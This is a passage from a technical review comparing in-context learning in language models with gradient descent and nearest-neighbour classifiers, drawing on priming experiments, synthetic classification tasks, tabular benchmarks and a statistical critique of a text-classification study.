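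*IA2* (2025) reports a similar gap in newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 4 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the demonstrations until it converged, then compared its activations with those of the original model given the same demonstrations in its prompt. The similarity was low across the models. Similarity rose considerably, and accuracy improved, when they first trained the model to reproduce the ICL activations and then fine-tuned it on the labels. Changes to the weights can therefore imitate ICL better than ordinary fine-tuning does, but finding those changes required training on activations from ICL itself.

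### Surprising examples have larger effects

The evidence for gradient descent comes from a different kind of test, which doesn't require choosing a fine-tuning procedure to represent ICL. English speakers can say "Alice gave Bob a book" (the double-object form) or "Alice gave a book to Bob" (the prepositional form). After hearing one form, people are more likely to use it themselves, which psychologists call structural priming. Priming is stronger when the form is unexpected for its verb (the inverse frequency effect). "Give" occurs more often in the double-object form, so a prepositional sentence with "give" primes more strongly than a double-object one.

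Gradient descent predicts the effect because the size of an update depends on the error. Suppose a model expects the prepositional form with probability 0.9 after one verb and 0.2 after another. A prepositional sentence then produces an error of 0.1 with the first verb and 0.8 with the second. Other things being equal, the sentence with the second verb changes the model eight times as much.

A plain similarity vote predicts no such difference. The first sentence adds a vote for the form it used, weighted by its similarity to the new sentence, regardless of how strongly the model expected that form beforehand. One-step GD from zero weights doesn't predict the effect either, because it starts with both forms equally likely. The test therefore checks for an error measured against prior knowledge, whereas the residuals discussed earlier depended on how well the other demonstrations predicted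 a label.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, ran this test on language models. They used 22 verbs to build 92,400 pairs of sentences that shared no content words. For each pair, they measured the model's preference for the prepositional form of the second sentence as that form's share of the two forms' combined probability. They plotted this preference against the bias of the first sentence's verb towards the prepositional form.

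The inverse frequency effect predicts a downward slope after both kinds of first sentence. As the verb's bias towards the prepositional form grows, a prepositional sentence becomes less surprising and pushes less towards that form, while a double-object sentence becomes more surprising and pushes harder away from it. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on single sentences produced negative slopes in both cases, as it should. These are the slopes for ICL when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave him a book":

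| Model | After a prepositional sentence | After a double-object sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086* |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059* | −0.099* |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078* | −0.078* |

An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. For GPT-3, the preference would be 7.8 percentage points lower with a verb that always takes the prepositional form than with one that never does. Ordinary priming changed the same preference by about 18 points, so the 7.8-point effect is modest but not negligible.

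The Llama and GPT-3 slopes were still negative with nouns instead of pronouns, but every interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn better from context with pronouns because such sentences are more common in training text. They also conclude that the effect grows with model size, but GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 also differ in their training data, and the three sizes of GPT-2 showed no effect. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) independently reports inverse frequency effects in language models.

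### Other explanations of the effect

Following psycholinguistics, Zhou and colleagues assume that only error-driven learning can produce the inverse frequency effect. This assumption is doubtful for language models because Bayesian inference can produce the effect without any gradient step.

Suppose a text comes from one of two equally likely writers. One doubles the usual odds of the prepositional form and the other halves them. If the verb normally takes that form 90% of the time, a prepositional sentence is likely from either writer, so seeing one raises the probability that the first writer wrote the text only from 50% to 54%. If the verb normally takes it 20% of the time, seeing a prepositional sentence raises the probability to 75%. The rarer sentence is better evidence about the writer, so it should change what a reader expects next by more.

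A modified vote could do the same. A model's activations after an unexpected phrase may differ from those after an expected one, and attention could use that difference to give surprising examples more weight. The result is therefore evidence against a vote based only on similarity, and for some mechanism that takes prior expectations into account, such as gradient descent or a modified vote.

In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error inside Llama-2-13B and two Llama 3 models. They averaged the activations at the verb of a sentence that followed several examples of one form. They then added the average to the activations at the verb of a new sentence with no examples before it, much as researchers do with function vectors. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's preference towards the form in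 the examples, as ordinary priming does.

The vectors didn't reproduce the inverse frequency effect. The slopes were positive, meaning that verbs with a stronger bias towards the prepositional form pushed the model further towards it. The vectors did contain something like an error signal, the difference between the verb's bias and the form in the examples. When the researchers edited this difference, the model's preferences shifted as error-driven learning predicts. But the unedited vectors didn't have that effect, so the model wasn't using the signal in this way.

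The researchers took their vectors only from the verb, which comes before the words that reveal the sentence's form. The error might have its effect at those later words, or through direct attention to the examples, which a vector added at a single position can't reproduce.

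## Language models on classification tasks with a known boundary

Researchers who make up a classification task know the correct label for every input. They can test a language model on any input, including those for which the methods in the earlier table predict different labels. They can also choose inputs and labels that the model learned little about in training.

With ordinary text, prior knowledge can hide what a model learns from the demonstrations. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped all the demonstrations' labels in six text tasks, so that positive reviews, for example, had the label "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels, while larger ones followed the demonstrations. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Labels such as "Foo" and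 "Bar" avoid this conflict between prior knowledge and the demonstrations.

A model may also have seen a public dataset in training. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, checked this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They removed every example of one class from the demonstrations, then asked the model to label those examples. A method that learns only from the demonstrations must score zero, because it can't give a label it has never seen, and all eight classical methods did score zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on the iris and breast cancer datasets, which appear in many tutorials.

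### A test with one missing combination

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used a test called partial exposure. Each input has two features. The first is A or B, and the second is X or W. The demonstrations AX and AW have one label, say 0, and BW has the label 1. The query is BX, the only combination missing from the demonstrations.

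The first feature alone explains all three labels, so a rule based on it gives BX the label 1. Comparing all features produces a tie, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Chan and colleagues call the first kind of answer rule-based and the second exemplar-based.

This distinction doesn't line up exactly with gradient descent and kNN. Suppose four numbers, each 0 or 1, record whether an input contains A, B, X or W, and the prompt shows each demonstration once. The methods then give these labels, if the linear models have no constant term:

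| Method | Label for BX |
|---|---|
| 1-NN | Tie |
| 3-NN | 0, by two votes to one |
| Gaussian kernel vote | 0, because AW adds some weight to that side |
| One-step GD | Tie |
| GD with two or more small steps | 1 |
| Converged linear classifier | 1 |

The first GD step gives A, B, X and W weights in the proportions −2, 1, −1 and 0, so B and X cancel. This step fits AX better than BW, so BW has more influence on the second step, which breaks the tie. The weights converge to −1, 1, 0 and 0, which is the rule. A rule-based answer is therefore consistent with many-step GD, while a tie is consistent with both 1-NN and one-step GD.

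Chan and colleagues first tested 12-layer transformers trained from scratch. In training, the query always belonged to one of three classes in the prompt, and the classes and labels changed with each prompt. Matching on one feature or on both would have solved these prompts, so the training favoured neither. Given BX, the transformers chose the labels of AX and BW about equally often, which is exemplar-based behaviour. The prompt also offered a third label, so they weren't just guessing. When the same kind of network learned the labels in its weights instead, it always followed the rule.

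The main prompts showed BW twice as often as the other inputs, to balance the labels. A kernel vote should favour 1 with this repetition and 0 without it. Chan and colleagues report the same pattern of results in both cases, so a plain kernel vote doesn't exactly describe these networks.

### Colours, shapes and invented labels

For a language model with 70 billion weights, Chan and colleagues used colours and shapes as the features and nonsense words as the labels. The query was a blue triangle:

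| Condition | Label "hib" | Label "fep" | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the label | Red triangle, red square | Blue square | fep |
| Shape predicts the label | Red triangle | Blue square, red square | hib |
| Control | Red triangle | Blue square | None |

Each demonstration appeared six times, in shuffled order. The control is necessary because a model may be biased towards one feature regardless of the labels, and this one was biased towards colour. Chan and colleagues therefore measured how much more often the model followed the predictive feature than in the control.

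The 70-billion-parameter model followed the predictive feature more often than in the control, for both colour and shape, so its behaviour was partly rule-based. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly as in the control, so it was nearly purely exemplar-based.

The colour condition differs from the control only by the red square, which shares neither colour nor shape with a blue triangle. In a kernel vote, the red square can only add weight to "hib", but the large model moved towards "fep". This is good evidence against a vote that always compares both features. It doesn't rule out a vote on colour alone, after earlier layers have picked out the relevant feature.

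Training data can also make small transformers follow rules. Chan and colleagues trained some on partial-exposure prompts in which BX always had BW's label, and these models then gave the rule's answer every time on new prompts. Adding layers or attention heads had no such effect. The researchers suggest that language contains enough rule-like structure to make large models follow rules too. This remains a conjecture, because they trained the small models to give exactly the answer they later tested for, and ordinary text trains models to do so at most indirectly.

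These results are from 2022, and the contrast between context and weights may not carry over to pretrained models. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models can generalise surprisingly narrowly, and that ICL generalises better in some cases.

### Linear classification in up to 64 dimensions

Wei and colleagues also tested a numerical task with a linear boundary. Each input was a list of whole numbers, each from 1 to 1,000. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of the numbers, with hidden weights, exceeded a threshold. The prompt contained 16 demonstrations from each side of the threshold.

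With 16 numbers per input, the largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat random guessing by 19 percentage points, while the smaller ones beat it by at most 9. The largest model stayed above chance with up to 64 numbers. Google's PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion weights, could all do the task with 8 numbers per input, the most that Wei and colleagues could fit in their prompts, and size made little difference. None of the models beat a support vector machine, a classical method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin.

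Better-than-chance accuracy here doesn't require fitting a linear classifier. Wei and colleagues generated the coefficients in the same way as the inputs, so the coefficients all appear to be positive, which would mean that increasing any number in an input moves it towards the same class. With many numbers per input and a threshold near the middle, adding up the numbers and ignoring the coefficients would give the right label about 83% of the time. The best Codex model's 69% accuracy on inputs of 16 numbers could therefore come from a rough estimate of how large the numbers are. The experiment also had no kNN baseline, so it can't provide evidence for one account over the other.

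### Irregular decision boundaries

When each input is just two numbers, one can map a model's answers across the whole input space. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, made such maps for several Llama models, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The correct boundary was a line, a circle or the curve between two interlocking half-moons. For each map, they queried a model at 2,500 points on a grid, using the same demonstrations each time.

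Even on the linear task, the models' maps were fragmented, and small changes in the input flipped the label. A decision tree, a neural network, 5-NN and a support vector machine all gave more regular maps. With more demonstrations, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B rose about as fast as that of the classical methods they were compared with, but their boundaries didn't become smoother. Larger models didn't have smoother boundaries either.

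A fragmented map rules out a linear classifier on the two input numbers, whose boundary would be a straight line, but it doesn't establish kNN. 1-NN can have a jagged boundary, but every patch of one label must contain a demonstration with that label. If a demonstration is the nearest one to a query, it is also the nearest to every point on the straight line between them, so all those points get its label. A patch without such a demonstration would therefore be evidence against 1-NN on the raw numbers, though kNN with $k=3$ or more can produce such patches.

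The fragments may also have little to do with the learning method. Zhao and colleagues found that the map changed when they reordered the demonstrations or swapped the labels "Foo" and "Bar". Storing Llama-2-7B's weights at lower precision flipped labels mainly where the model was close to 50–50. A language model also processes numbers as tokens, so two numbers that are close in value may be far apart in its internal representation. A kNN or linear classifier working on that representation could look irregular on the original grid.

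An irregular boundary isn't evidence against gradient descent in general, because a Llama model's boundary stayed irregular when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations themselves. But fine-tuning on many other synthetic classification tasks smoothed the boundary. Training on linear tasks alone was enough to smooth the boundaries on non-linear tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. Small transformers trained from scratch for this purpose also learned smooth boundaries, so the architecture doesn't necessarily produce irregular ones.

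*Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar non-smooth boundary in a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 fine-tuned on tables. The paper notes a resemblance to nearest neighbours but argues that the model does more than average nearby labels. Testing this requires comparing the model's labels with those of a nearest-neighbour classifier point by point.

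### Claude Opus 4.6 in two dimensions and in many

Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 252 configurations of classical methods to find the best match. They used twenty two-dimensional tasks, including spirals, checkerboards and circles, each with 60 demonstrations and a grid of 400 queries. Claude had no tools, so it couldn't write a program to fit a classifier.

The closest matches were kNN with a small $k$ and Gaussian processes with a narrow kernel, which agreed with Claude on 91–92% of the grid. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random, with nearby inputs likely to have similar values. For regression, its prediction is

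$$\hat y=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,$$

where $k_*$ holds the kernel values between the query and the demonstrations, $K$ holds those between every pair of demonstrations, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The inverse makes each demonstration's influence depend on the others, which doesn't happen in a kernel vote. With $\sigma^2=0$, this is also the prediction that kernel GD approaches after many steps from zero.

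The near-tie is therefore evidence for local methods over global ones, but not for voting over gradient descent. The agreement is also the highest of 252 attempts, and any two accurate classifiers agree on most points in an easy grid.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, found similar signs of locality in regression. They gave Qwen3 models up to 49 noisy measurements of functions with one to four inputs. The models' errors were well below those expected of 1-NN and often approached those of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. 1-NN is a weak baseline here because the noise had the same variance as the functions. Even copying a label measured at the query's exact location would give the same average squared error as always predicting the functions' mean.

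Akata and colleagues also found that rough kernels fitted the models' predictions better than smooth ones did. Rough kernels also fitted predictions from a smooth Gaussian process better, so the result was partly an artefact of the measure. After a correction, narrow kernels still fitted the models best.

Claude stopped matching classical methods as the number of columns grew. Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of columns in 31 datasets using random projections, which mix the original columns into a chosen number of new ones. Claude's accuracy fell with more columns, while all eight classical methods held steady or improved. From about 16 columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. It could still find and copy the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it, so it could read the table.

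They also spread each two-dimensional task over 4 to 64 columns. The points still lay on a plane, and the classical methods, including kNN, kept their accuracy, but Claude's again dropped quickly. A model that computed distances accurately and took a vote among the nearest points would have been largely unaffected.

In higher dimensions, the best of the 252 configurations agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. Adding artificial noise to the classical methods improved this by at most 0.64 points. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that no classical method in their collection explains Claude's answers, even with noise. However, these results don't fully exclude a noisy kNN vote. In a two-class task, a model that took a kNN vote and then flipped 35% of the labels at random would agree with kNN on only 65% of queries. Adding separate random flips to the kNN predictions would lower the agreement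 further.

### Tables with 8 to 512 demonstrations

Real tables don't have a known boundary, but researchers can limit the use of prior knowledge by leaving out the column names. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this on a main set of 32 datasets. They rescaled numerical values to whole numbers from 0 to 999 and compared language models with distance-weighted 8-NN and a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. Their model, MachineLearningLM, is Qwen-2.5-7B further trained on about three million synthetic tasks.

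| Demonstrations | kNN | Random forest | GPT-5 mini | o3-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| 16 | 60.1% | 63.5% | 60.0% | 58.6% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| 32 | 63.4% | 68.0% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 128 | 68.1% | 74.3% | 61.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| 512 | 71.1% | 77.7% | 62.5% | 58.8% | 60.1% | 75.3% |

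With eight demonstrations, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than kNN. With 16 they were level, and with 512 kNN led by 8.6 points. kNN improves with more demonstrations because the nearest ones get closer to the query. The three general-purpose models gained much less from the added demonstrations, so they can't have been running this kNN accurately over the whole prompt. They could still have been taking a vote, but with a poor measure of distance or over only some of the demonstrations.

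MachineLearningLM gained almost as much as the random forest and stayed within 2.4 points of it. Dong and colleagues began its training by having it imitate a random forest, but similar accuracy alone doesn't show that it works like one. It has the same architecture as the original Qwen model, yet their accuracies differ by 15 points with 512 demonstrations. Part of this gap arises because MachineLearningLM also combined its answers over five orderings of the demonstrations. Since the architecture is the same, the weakness of general-purpose models on such tables seems to come largely from what they were trained to do.

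TabICL, the tabular transformer described earlier, reached 80.9% with 512 demonstrations. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) connects such models to kNN. It treats them as separate from language models because tabular models train directly on in-context prediction.

### A vote over the same eight neighbours

In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use neighbours when they don't have to search a long prompt for them. For each query, they selected the eight nearest examples in advance and gave them to four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and to distance-weighted kNN, on 19 datasets. When the examples were selected from all the training data, kNN was right 85.50% of the time and the best model, Gemma3-27B, 85.26%, a difference well within the margin of error. The other three models were 1.9 to 3.5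 points behind kNN.

The models and kNN again had similar accuracy but behaved differently. When no more than four of the eight neighbours shared a label, three of the four models were more accurate than kNN, Gemma3-27B by 3.6 points. When five to seven neighbours agreed, all four models were less accurate than kNN, and Qwen3-8B was 9.9 points behind when five agreed. When all eight agreed, the models almost always gave the same label as kNN.

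The models therefore don't simply reproduce the distance-weighted vote. They differ from it mainly when the neighbours disagree, but it is less clear what they do instead. The prompts contained column names and a task description, so some of the gains on split votes could come from prior knowledge. In the neighbourhoods farthest from the query, all four models did worse than kNN even on split votes.

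Phi-3 outperformed kNN on the same retrieved examples, but only after further training on tables, which MachineLearningLM also needed.

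## Language models against kNN and logistic regression on text classification

Narnoli and Surdeanu compared three language models with kNN and logistic regression on ordinary text, giving every method the same demonstrations. They concluded that ICL behaves more like kNN than logistic regression. In their results, the language models often agree with both classifiers, but kNN's lead is too small, and depends too much on one dataset, to support that conclusion.

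### The same demonstrations for every method

The study, published in December 2025, used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning, ranked the training texts by similarity to each query. The top $k$ texts became the demonstrations, with $k$ set to 1, 10, 20 or 30. The language models received them in the prompt, kNN predicted their majority label, and logistic regression was trained on them anew for each query.

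AG News and News Category sort news stories into four and ten topics. AuTexTification asks whether a person or a machine wrote a text, Implicit Prompts whether a text is offensive, and SST-2 whether a film review is positive. The sixth dataset consists of tweets. Each test used between 872 and 1,655 queries. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations:

| Dataset | kNN | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Qwen |
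|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88% | 88% | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| News Category | 82% | 83% | 87% | 86% | 82% |
| AuTexTification | 59% | 58% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| Implicit Prompts | 78% | 78% | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| SST-2 | 72% | 73% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Tweets ("SemEval-2019") | 46% | 56% | 70% | 62% | 59% |

On AG News, all five methods scored within a point of each other. On SST-2, the language models led by about 20 points, and GPT-4o-mini scored 92% with either one demonstration or thirty.

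Narnoli and Surdeanu seem to have misnamed the tweet dataset. They cite a SemEval task on offensive language, but their labels are positive, negative, neutral and irrelevant. These labels and the dataset's size match the Twitter data that *Dataset Overview* and *Twitter Sentiment Analysis* describe, where the task is to judge sentiment towards a particular entity, such as a video game.

### Agreement beyond chance

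To compare the methods' labels query by query, Narnoli and Surdeanu used Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. If two methods give the same label on a share $P_o$ of the queries, and would do so on a share $P_c$ by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_c}{1-P_c},\qquad P_c=\sum_c p_1(c)\,p_2(c),$$

where $p_1(c)$ and $p_2(c)$ are the shares of queries to which each method gives label $c$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For example, suppose a model labels 60% of reviews positive, kNN labels 50% positive, and they agree on 80%. Chance agreement is $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.5=0.5$, so kappa is $0.3/0.5=0.6$.

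Kappa becomes unstable when one label dominates. Suppose a model calls 46 of 50 texts offensive and the other four not offensive. If kNN calls one of those four not offensive and the other 49 texts offensive, the two methods agree on 47 texts and kappa is 0.38. If kNN changes that one answer and calls all 50 texts offensive, they agree on 46 and kappa falls to zero.

Kappa also rises when both methods are accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of cases even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa doesn't correct for this, because it adjusts only for how often each method uses each label. Replacing $P_c$ with the agreement expected from the two accuracies alone does correct for it. With two labels and accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, that agreement is $a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$.

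The next table applies this correction to GPT-4o-mini and kNN with ten demonstrations. The first and third columns of figures come from Narnoli and Surdeanu's results on all queries. The other two are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels.

| Dataset | Same label | Expected from accuracy alone | Cohen's kappa | Kappa corrected for accuracy |
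|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| News Category | 84% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| AuTexTification | 56% | 51% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Implicit Prompts | 93% | 66% | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SST-2 | 72% | 68% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Tweets | 49% | 38% | 0.30 | 0.18 |

(The original kappa for News Category looks too low for 84% agreement over ten labels, so one of those two figures may be wrong.)

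On SST-2, the model and kNN agree mostly because both are often right, and their errors overlap little more than those of two unrelated classifiers would. On Implicit Prompts, where most texts are offensive, both label nearly everything offensive and so make the same errors. This needn't mean that they share a method, since a program that always answered "offensive" would also agree with them.

### Relevance and agreement

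Narnoli and Surdeanu suspected that language models behave like kNN and logistic regression when the demonstrations are relevant, meaning that they closely match the query for the task at hand. For a headline about airlines cutting flights at Chicago's O'Hare airport, all but one of the ten retrieved headlines were relevant; the exception was about job cuts at American Airlines. For a tweet about streaming video games, none of the ten was relevant.

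One person judged the relevance of the demonstrations for 50 queries per dataset, or 1,550 demonstrations per dataset. A second person judged 60 of them, and the two annotators' kappa was about 0.7. The language models also judged relevance, and labelled far more demonstrations relevant. On SST-2, with ten demonstrations per query, the human annotator labelled 60% of them relevant, compared with 97% for GPT-4o-mini.

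These are the human relevance scores and the kappas between GPT-4o-mini and kNN for the same 50 queries, with 20 demonstrations each:

| Dataset | Relevant demonstrations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 70% | 0.87 |
| Implicit Prompts | 63% | 0.54 |
| News Category | 55% | 0.84 |
| SST-2 | 47% | 0.57 |
| AuTexTification | 27% | 0.02 |
| Tweets | 15% | 0.34 |

The correlation between the two columns is $r=0.795$, which gives $R^2=0.631$. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this to mean that relevance can explain up to 63.1% of the similarity in behaviour.

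However, the correlation is based on six data points. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with no relationship. With 20 demonstrations, the correlation was weaker for Llama (0.52) and Qwen (0.51). When Qwen itself was used to judge relevance, the correlation was −0.04.

The datasets also differ in ways other than relevance. No method exceeds 60% accuracy on AuTexTification with any number of demonstrations, and two methods close to guessing can hardly agree much. Correcting for accuracy doesn't remove the link, though. With ten demonstrations, human relevance correlates at 0.76 with the corrected kappas in the earlier table and at 0.71 with the original ones. The pattern may well be real, but six datasets are too few to establish it.

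Relevant demonstrations also tend to share a label, which makes it easy for a language model and kNN to agree. On AG News, all ten demonstrations had the same label for 49% of queries, compared with 5% on AuTexTification and on the tweets. For those AG News queries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer as kNN 99.4% of the time. Such queries can't distinguish the nearest-neighbour account from the gradient-descent account, because almost any method that learns from the demonstrations would give that answer. When the labels were mixed, GPT-4o-mini agreed with kNN on 82% of queries on AG News, 66% on SST-2 and 55% on AuTexTification. SST-2 and AuTexTification have only two labels, so unrelated answers would match about half the time.

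Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that their correlation doesn't show that relevance causes the agreement. They propose giving the same model good and bad demonstrations on the same dataset, which would remove the differences between datasets.

### Whether kNN is really closer

Narnoli and Surdeanu base their preference for kNN partly on the kappas, which they describe as "small but consistently higher" for kNN than for logistic regression. Averaging their published kappas over the six datasets gives these results, based on 50 queries per dataset:

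| Model | Demonstrations | kNN | Logistic regression | kNN, without Implicit Prompts | Logistic regression, without Implicit Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama | 10 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Llama | 20 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen | 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 20 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

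With all six datasets included, kNN leads in five rows and logistic regression in one. The overall means are 0.52 for kNN and 0.51 for logistic regression. Without Implicit Prompts, logistic regression is ahead by less than 0.01. In the 36 comparisons behind the table, kNN has the higher kappa 21 times and logistic regression 13 times, with two ties, so the advantage isn't consistent.

The difference also amounts to very few answers. With two equally common labels and 50 queries, changing one answer from disagreement to agreement raises kappa by 0.04. For GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations, the kappas for kNN add up to only 0.09 more than those for logistic regression, which is roughly two or three answers out of 300.

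Implicit Prompts contributes most to kNN's lead over logistic regression, with a kappa of 0.39 for kNN and 0.19 for logistic regression. It is also the dataset where one answer can change kappa the most. With 20 demonstrations, the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and kNN on this dataset was 0.54 for the 50 queries but 0.28 for the whole test set. Narnoli and Surdeanu report kappas on the whole test sets for kNN but not for logistic regression, so the two can be compared only on the small samples.

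On the tweets, logistic regression's predictions were closer than kNN's to those of all three language models, with both 10 and 20 demonstrations. Logistic regression was also clearly more accurate than kNN, and the language models were generally more accurate than both. They would therefore tend to agree more with logistic regression even if they worked like neither method.

Another argument for kNN is that the $R^2$ between human relevance and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with kNN grows steadily from 0.31 to 0.63 as $k$ rises from 1 to 20, while for logistic regression it falls from 0.31 to 0.27. Both start at 0.31 because logistic regression can't learn from a single example, so the study replaces it with 1-NN at $k=1$. For the other models, the $R^2$ for kNN rises and then falls. With one, ten and twenty demonstrations, it is 0.10, 0.44 and 0.27 for Llama, and 0.28, 0.48 and 0.26 for Qwen.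 A closer link between relevance and agreement also doesn't mean that there is more agreement.

### A vote that ignores distance

In this study, Sentence-BERT retrieves the $k$ texts nearest to the query as demonstrations, and the kNN baseline takes an unweighted vote over all $k$ of them. The baseline therefore predicts the most common label in the prompt. After retrieval, the demonstrations' distances to the query don't affect the prediction, except perhaps to break ties.

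A language model could therefore match this baseline perfectly by counting labels, without comparing the query with any demonstration. Real models are known to be biased towards frequent labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* traces research on this majority-label bias back to 2021.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) also reports the bias in language models that grade answers. Demonstrations skewed towards acceptance had a large effect, but those skewed towards rejection had little. In *BiasICL* (2025), the rate at which models diagnosed a disease from medical images rose almost linearly with that disease's share of the demonstrations.

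The nearest-neighbour account attributes the search for similar examples to attention, but here that search took place before the language model received the prompt. The choice of search method affects every classifier that uses the results. When Wang and colleagues, in experiments on tables, switched from searching by the distance between rows' feature values to searching by text embeddings, kNN's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.9%, and that of the language model Gemma3-12B fell from 84.2% to 68.5%. When the accuracies of a model and kNN rise and fall together like this, the cause may be the retrieval they share.

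Narnoli and Surdeanu also tried a weighted kNN, in which each vote counts in proportion to its similarity, and included the similarity scores in the language models' prompts. The weighting hardly changed kNN's accuracy. This is unsurprising, because four demonstrations can outvote six only if their average similarity is more than 1.5 times as high, and the nearest texts in a large collection usually have similar scores. They published kappas only for the unweighted vote.

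### Different features for the two classifiers

According to an appendix to the study, logistic regression used TF-IDF features, which give each word a number that rises with its frequency in a text and falls with the number of texts that contain it. kNN found neighbours using Sentence-BERT embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text. The baselines therefore differ in both algorithm and representation, and a difference in kappa could come from either.

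The difference matters most for short texts. Suppose the query is "Utterly charming" and one demonstration is "Superb acting and a moving story". Sentence-BERT can place the two close together even though they share no words. If none of the demonstrations contains "utterly" or "charming", every TF-IDF feature of the query is zero, and logistic regression predicts from its constant term alone. That constant usually favours the majority label, so logistic regression then gives the same answer as kNN. This may be one reason the two sets of kappas are so close.

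Isolating the effect of the algorithm would require running both classifiers on the same features, such as the Sentence-BERT vectors or the language model's own hidden states. The choice of logistic regression also limits the conclusion. Narnoli and Surdeanu note that ICL might be closer to a non-linear classifier trained by gradient descent, such as a feed-forward network. It might also be closer to one-step GD, whose predictions can be much more like a similarity vote than those of a converged linear classifier. The abstract presents the result as evidence that "the attention mechanism behaves more similarly to kNN than GD", but the study compares only outputs and never examines attention.

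### Prior knowledge when the demonstrations are poor

Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the language models' lead on datasets such as SST-2 to prior knowledge, which kNN and logistic regression lack. The language models can rely on this knowledge when the demonstrations are of little use.

To test whether the models ignore poor demonstrations, the study compared the labels each model gave with ten poor demonstrations to those it gave with none, on 50 queries per dataset. Agreement (kappa) for GPT-4o-mini was 0.86 on AG News, 0.98 on News Category and 0.96 on AuTexTification, but only 0.13 on the tweets. For Llama and Qwen on AuTexTification, it was 0.09 and 0.05. The study describes the vast majority of the values as substantial to near-perfect, but only 7 of the 18 reach 0.61, where "substantial" begins by the usual convention. The explanation fits GPT-4o-mini fairly well and the other two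 models much less well.

The test also doesn't compare a model's labels with good demonstrations to its labels with none. If these were as similar as its labels with poor demonstrations and with none, the model would be relying on prior knowledge even when the demonstrations are good. Results on SST-2 give some reason to suspect this. Even when all ten demonstrations had the same label, GPT-4o-mini gave a different label on 12.5% of queries. Across the whole dataset, the published accuracies and agreement rates imply that it was right in about 85% of its disagreements with kNN.

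Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, directly measured the influence of the demonstrations' labels. They used three datasets: sentences from party manifestos, reports of protests in the United States and reports of political violence in Pakistan. In each dataset, they kept the retrieved texts fixed and swapped two labels, such as "protest" and "rally". kNN and logistic regression treat labels as arbitrary names, so the swap would switch every prediction of either label. On the test sets, Mistral-7B switched 45% to 70% of such predictions, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.3-70B switched 69% to 89%.

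The labels in the prompt therefore strongly influenced the predictions, but the models didn't treat them as arbitrary. When the prompt also contained the original definitions of the categories, Llama switched only 9% of these predictions on the manifestos, but still 79% on the reports from Pakistan. How much a model relies on its demonstrations evidently depends on the task and the rest of the prompt.

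### Replacing the language model with kNN

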